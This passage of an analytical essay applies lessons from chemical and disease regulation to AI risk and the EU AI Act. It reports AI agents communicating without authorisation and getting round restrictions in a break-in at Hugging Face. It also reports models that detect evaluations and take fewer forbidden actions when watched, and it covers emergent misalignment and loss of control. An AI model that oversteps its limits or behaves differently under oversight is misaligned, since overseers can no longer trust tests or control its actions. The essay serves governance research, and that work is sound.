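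Nobody seems to have proposed before 2025 that one model could pass a preference for wolves to another through filtered numbers, but part of the idea had been published ten years earlier. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one that recognised handwritten digits, and left every example of the digit 3 out of the small model's training. After a slight adjustment, the small model still recognised nearly all the 3s in a test. It was copying the larger model's full set of probabilities, which contain much more information than a list of numbers, but the experiment showed that a student model can learn things from a teacher model that its training examples don't contain.

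### Laboratory surprises and real harms

| Case | Had anyone proposed it? | Were the pieces available? | Did decision-makers have them? | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and delusions | Yes, in 2023 | Yes | Some of them | In the world, though the cause is unproven |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | In the world, during a company test |
| Emergent misalignment | Apparently not | In part | Probably some of them | In the laboratory |
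| Subliminal learning | Apparently not | In part | Probably some of them | In the laboratory |

So of the four, only emergent misalignment and subliminal learning look like effects that nobody had thought of, though people probably could have thought of both. That judgement is provisional, because AI researchers often discuss ideas on forums and inside companies, and an earlier proposal could still turn up in an old post or memo.

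Both techniques were already in commercial use. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune GPT-4o since August 2024, and developers routinely train models on other models' output. A customer could therefore have produced either effect by accident, but nobody seems to have traced a real injury to one. Wang and colleagues offer some reassurance about ordinary use. They found that training on natural, human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

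The Hugging Face case may be a milder example of training that generalises further than its designers intended. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions. If OpenAI is right, unintended generalisation has already contributed to harm outside the laboratory. But it is much easier to foresee that agents trained to cooperate might do so in forbidden ways than that a model trained to write insecure code might praise Hitler.

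## Does ignorance about AI resemble ignorance about chemicals and disease?

Ignorance about AI only partly resembles ignorance about chemicals and disease. For decades, people have described the worst harms they fear from AI, so those harms are uncertain rather than unforeseen, whereas in 1930 nobody had suggested that refrigerants could damage the ozone layer. The resemblance is closer for a new model's capabilities and the effects of years of daily use, because nobody can list either in full. AI differs from the chemicals in that it spreads much faster, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

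### The case for the comparison

Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and dangers. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, society depends on it. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can solve this, because surprises will remain. He recommends introducing a technology in small steps, with monitoring, a way to stop, and approval from a democratically legitimate body.

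Linnet Taylor applies a similar idea to AI in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, arguing that AI companies are experimenting on the public without the checks that protect patients in medical research. Her examples of unforeseen effects are students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. These are weak examples of ignorance, because researchers already knew that language models make things up, and it was obvious that students could cheat with a program that writes essays on request.

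A better argument concerns the limits of testing. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) points out that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) may cover only the abilities their designers know about. Larger models sometimes have abilities that smaller versions lack, and researchers can't reliably predict when these will appear, though some think their sudden appearance is partly a result of how researchers measure ability. Mollen concludes that people can learn some things about a model only by using it in real conditions. This argument doesn't rely on the idea that every new technology is a social experiment, which some critics think makes the word "experiment" too broad to explain anything.

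The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain prefers to think of machine learning "kind of as asbestos" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). He means that it ends up everywhere without anyone knowingly installing it, and may have hidden effects that people discover when it is too late to remove. In his example of how image software can fail, students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat and got Google's software to identify it as guacamole with complete certainty (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

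Researchers already knew about that flaw, so it doesn't illustrate ignorance either. Zittrain's idea of "intellectual debt", which means using something because it works before anyone can explain why, is a better example. Companies often use machine learning this way, much as doctors use some drugs. Thalidomide, for example, went on sale 53 years before researchers found the protein it binds to.

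The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of PFAS to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, so this is a case of concealment rather than societal ignorance. The essay is more useful on harms that build up slowly. If a hiring program always ranks some candidates a little lower, they may miss out on many jobs over the years without any single decision looking wrong.

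Burns (2025), in *Europe's Regulatory Failure on Generative AI and Mental Health*, applies the *Late lessons* volumes directly to AI, arguing that the European Union should treat chatbots' effects on mental health as a possible public health crisis. He thinks the study of 88 alleged false alarms almost rules out the danger of overreaction, but such a selected group of cases can't support that conclusion. He is more convincing when he complains that the European Commission's AI Office does not seem to have involved medical experts significantly. That would be a case of institutional ignorance, which the Commission could reduce by consulting psychiatrists.

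### The case against it

Many warnings about AI are older than the technology they concern. *Artificial Tikkun Olam* (2020) mentions two early critics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early program that imitated a therapist. In 1960 Wiener warned that people who can't effectively interfere with a machine should be sure it has the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described machines that could design better machines and soon far surpass human intelligence.

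Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the danger that AI will cause human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. They add that most experts who give such warnings don't claim that the probability is high, only that nobody can rule the outcome out. This is uncertainty in the strict sense, where the possible harm is known but its probability isn't.

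Whether or not these lawyers are right about international law, the situation they describe differs from that of CFCs in 1930. A government that worries about losing control of AI can require ways to shut systems down, even if it doesn't know how the loss of control would happen. No government in 1930 could have prepared in this way for ozone loss.

But "loss of control" covers many possible events, just as "harm to the fetus" covered missing limbs, and such a broad warning may not be enough to work out what to test. Someone could have predicted that AI would one day become dangerous without guessing that training a chatbot on insecure code would make it praise Hitler. As with asbestos, whether society is ignorant about AI depends on which effect and which year we consider.

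The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gives a fairly good account of the acknowledged unknowns. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. The evidence on some social effects, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, is still at an early stage. David Gee calls unknowns like these gaps in knowledge, as distinct from ignorance, which no report can list because it concerns things nobody has thought of.

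### Speed and latency

The worst effects of asbestos and DES took decades to appear. Faults in AI systems have often appeared sooner, sometimes within days of a release. The shorter delay makes it easier to connect the harm with its cause, as it did with thalidomide.

AI could still have slow effects that nobody has had time to see. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If chatbots harmed children and the harm took about 19 years to appear, as the cancer in DES daughters did, the first cases would appear around 2041. There is no particular reason to expect such harm, but short studies can't rule it out.

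The number of people exposed to AI has grown quickly. OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled about every eight months. Demand for CFCs grew by 10 per cent a year after 1950, doubling about every seven years. If a harm took two years to appear, CFC use would grow by 21 per cent in that time at these rates, and ChatGPT use would grow eightfold. Tonnes of gas and numbers of users are different measures, and ChatGPT can't keep growing at this rate, because three more doublings would bring it to 6.4 billion users. Still, a regulator who waits for evidence has much less time than one who dealt with CFCs.

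In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a more reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and changing how organisations work. The last step is slow, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Such a slow pace would give society time to notice problems and adapt.

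This is a good reason not to treat the number of users as a measure of dependence. It applies less well to harms from private use, because a lonely person can start talking to a chatbot for hours a day without waiting for an employer to reorganise. Slow diffusion also helps only if someone is looking for harm and is willing to act on it. The asbestos industry grew gradually for most of a century, and governments did not use the time well.

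### Taking a model back

CFCs stay in the air for decades after factories stop making them. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at once, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Few of the technologies in the agency's volumes were this easy to withdraw.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall all the copies, and users can remove safeguards fairly easily. This resembles the persistence of PCBs, except that a copied model does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas PCBs in the mud keep getting into fish. Published weights also let outsiders look for faults, as Nief and colleagues did with subliminal learning.

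A model may still have effects after it is withdrawn. Other companies may have built it into products and forgotten about it. A hidden trait could also pass to newer models trained on its output, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, but for now it is only plausible that traits would persist this way.

Dependence on a few models makes any hidden fault more serious, much as the near-monopolies of asbestos and CFCs did. If thousands of products use the same model, they can all develop the same fault on the same day. Using models from several companies would help, but perhaps less than expected, because companies use similar methods and overlapping training data. Several groups have produced emergent misalignment in different models, so a fault of that kind need not be limited to one company.

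### Tests that a model can recognise

Researchers are better equipped to look for some AI harms than Jensen was to find PCBs. A company can search old chatbot conversations for problems nobody had in mind when it stored them. But outsiders usually can't, and the conversations won't show whether a user is losing skills or friends. Monitoring is limited even in medicine, where AI products need approval. Burns cites an analysis of 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1995 and 2023. It found that only 9 per cent of the approvals included a study designed in advance to follow the device after it went on sale.

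Another problem with testing AI is that a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested. Chemical testing doesn't have this problem, because a rat's liver responds to a dose in the same way whether or not the rat is in an experiment. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The model best at telling them apart, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one example of each kind, it would rate the one from a test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

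Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they thought someone was evaluating them than when they did not. The researchers also altered the models' written reasoning and found some evidence that awareness of being evaluated caused the difference.

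A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the probability that a model misbehaves in a real task, and *r* the probability that it recognises a test. If it always behaves well when it recognises one, the rate of misbehaviour that testers see is

*q* × (1 − *r*)

With *q* = 1 per cent and *r* = 0, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one case. With *r* = 0.9, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and with *r* = 1 it is zero however many tests are run. Toxicologists can often detect a rare effect by using more animals, but AI testers also have to make their tests look like ordinary work, study the model's internal activity, or watch it after release.

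### What the EU's AI Act counts as risk

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which is close to how the European Environment Agency uses the word. Read literally, this definition leaves out ignorance and doesn't fit uncertainty well. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) similarly argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm.

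The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use and does not require officials to calculate a probability for every product. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for others, such as hiring and policing. Most remaining uses have light duties or none. Providers of high-risk systems must look for known and reasonably foreseeable dangers. A similar rule for asbestos in 1931 would not have covered mesothelioma.

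Fry also describes the EU's meat inspection system, which looks for named dangers such as salmonella, and suggests that the BSE scandal might explain why regulators adopted this approach. If so, it is an odd response, because an inspector checking carcasses for salmonella in 1980 could not have found the prions that cause BSE.

Several parts of the Act could still catch a surprise, although the duties for high-risk systems do not fully apply yet:

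- Providers of high-risk systems must collect information about them after sale and use it to look for new dangers.
- High-risk systems must keep automatic logs.
- Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and sooner if someone dies.
- Authorities can demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.
- The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list.

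Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents. Under the accompanying code of practice, they are asked to assess four specific dangers, including loss of control, and to look for others. So the EU deals with some uncertainties, regardless of what its definition of risk implies.

Incident reporting depends on somebody suspecting AI. A provider has to report once it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. One German family did not think to mention thalidomide to Lenz, and doctors today may not ask a patient with delusions whether they use chatbots. A slow or common harm could go unreported even if every company obeyed the law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that people detect incidents too late, disagree about what counts as one,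 and often have response plans that exist only on paper.

Supporters of the Act see it as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) praises its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, and its provisions for real-world testing. These could reveal effects that laboratory tests miss. But a one-year sandbox can't show what happens after ten years. Taylor also doubts that anyone can keep generative AI in a sandbox, because so many ordinary products already contain it.

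The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) objects that precautionary rules written for older kinds of AI do not suit generative models. It prefers separate rules for particular applications. Separate rules would let people who understand medicine or finance judge the dangers in their own field, but would be less likely to catch a fault that starts in a shared model and appears in every field at once.

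### Which of the twelve lessons carry over

Neither *Late lessons* volume has a chapter on AI, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the chemical and disease cases.

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge ignorance | Yes | Tests cover only effects that someone has thought of |
| 2. Monitor for the long term | Yes, for harms society can recover from | Researchers must also record which version people used, because models change so often |
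| 3. Look for blind spots | Yes | Developers had no release test for flattery |
| 4. Connect disciplines | Yes | Psychiatrists knew things that engineers needed |
| 5. Study real conditions of use | Yes, but it is harder | A model may recognise a test |
| 6. Examine claimed benefits | Yes | DES shows that a popular product may not work |
| 7. Favour diverse technologies | In part | It could make some dangers worse |
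| 8. Use lay knowledge | Yes, for visible harms | Job applicants can't see how a program ranked them |
| 9. Consider different values | Yes | People disagree about which harms are acceptable |
| 10. Keep regulators independent | Yes, but it is harder | Companies control access to the most capable models |
| 11. Remove institutional obstacles | Yes | Warnings at OpenAI did not reach everyone who needed them |
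| 12. Act on reasonable concern | Yes, if the action fits the danger | A withdrawn model can return, but some harms can't be undone |

Using diverse technologies can increase the average harm if one bad system is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose again that each technology has an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect, but that one or more defects cause 100 units of harm in total. The average harm rises from 5 units with one technology to about 23 with five. Having many AI developers might therefore be worse than having a few careful ones if the danger is that a system escapes control, although a few developers would also have more power.

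Monitoring has a similar limit, because it helps only if a warning comes before the disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear warning may never come. AI systems might not do anything clearly alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous, and people may get used to each small step. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against this, since it was alarming and people stopped it. But OpenAI's staff had dismissed an earlier alarm, which fits the essay's argument.

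One response is to decide in advance what should count as a warning. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose asking experts which advances AI would need to make and how these depend on each other. An advance that opens the way to many others can then serve as a warning, or "canary". Agreeing on warnings in advance makes them harder to explain away, but it works only for dangers the experts can imagine.

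Records of past incidents can help in a similar way. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, a tool that uses a developer's prompt to find reports of incidents in similar applications. A similar tool would have helped with institutional ignorance in cases such as MTBE. But such a search is unlikely to reveal a harm unlike any on record.

The comparison can still be useful even though some of its lessons fail for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology in ways that don't require the two to be alike, for example to learn what would not work for AI. Limits on persistent chemicals would not work for software, which has no half-life, but the reason for those limits still applies.

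### A substitute for persistence

A substitute for persistence would also have to be useful without anyone knowing what the harm is. One candidate for AI is how much use would take place before anyone could stop it:

exposure = number of users × (time to notice harm + time to end use)

Nobody can know how long an unknown harm will take to notice, but a regulator can compare products by assuming the same time for each. Suppose it is six months. A hosted chatbot with 100 million users, which the company can withdraw within a week of noticing the harm, would cause about 52 million person-years of exposure. A published model with one million users, who keep running it for ten years after the harm is noticed, would cause 10.5 million. A product that is easy to recall can therefore cause more exposure than one that is hard to recall, so regulators should screen products for both reach and reversibility.

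Counting users is not enough for systems that act on their own, because one user can run thousands of agents. It would also make sense to ask what a system can do without a person's approval, such as spending money, running code or contacting other computers. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that systems that keep producing new things over long periods could cause new kinds of harm that are hard to anticipate, and that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty at the same time.

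Screening products for these properties would be far from perfect, since ordinary operating systems also reach billions of people and are hard to replace. A regulator could reasonably use the screen to decide which products need slower release, closer monitoring or a tested way to shut them down, and reserve bans for cases with more evidence of danger.

The AI Act already contains part of such a screen. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use a model and how independently it can act. But the Act exempts developers who publish their weights under an open licence from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk. There are good reasons to encourage open research, though these developers would find it hardest to withdraw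 a model.
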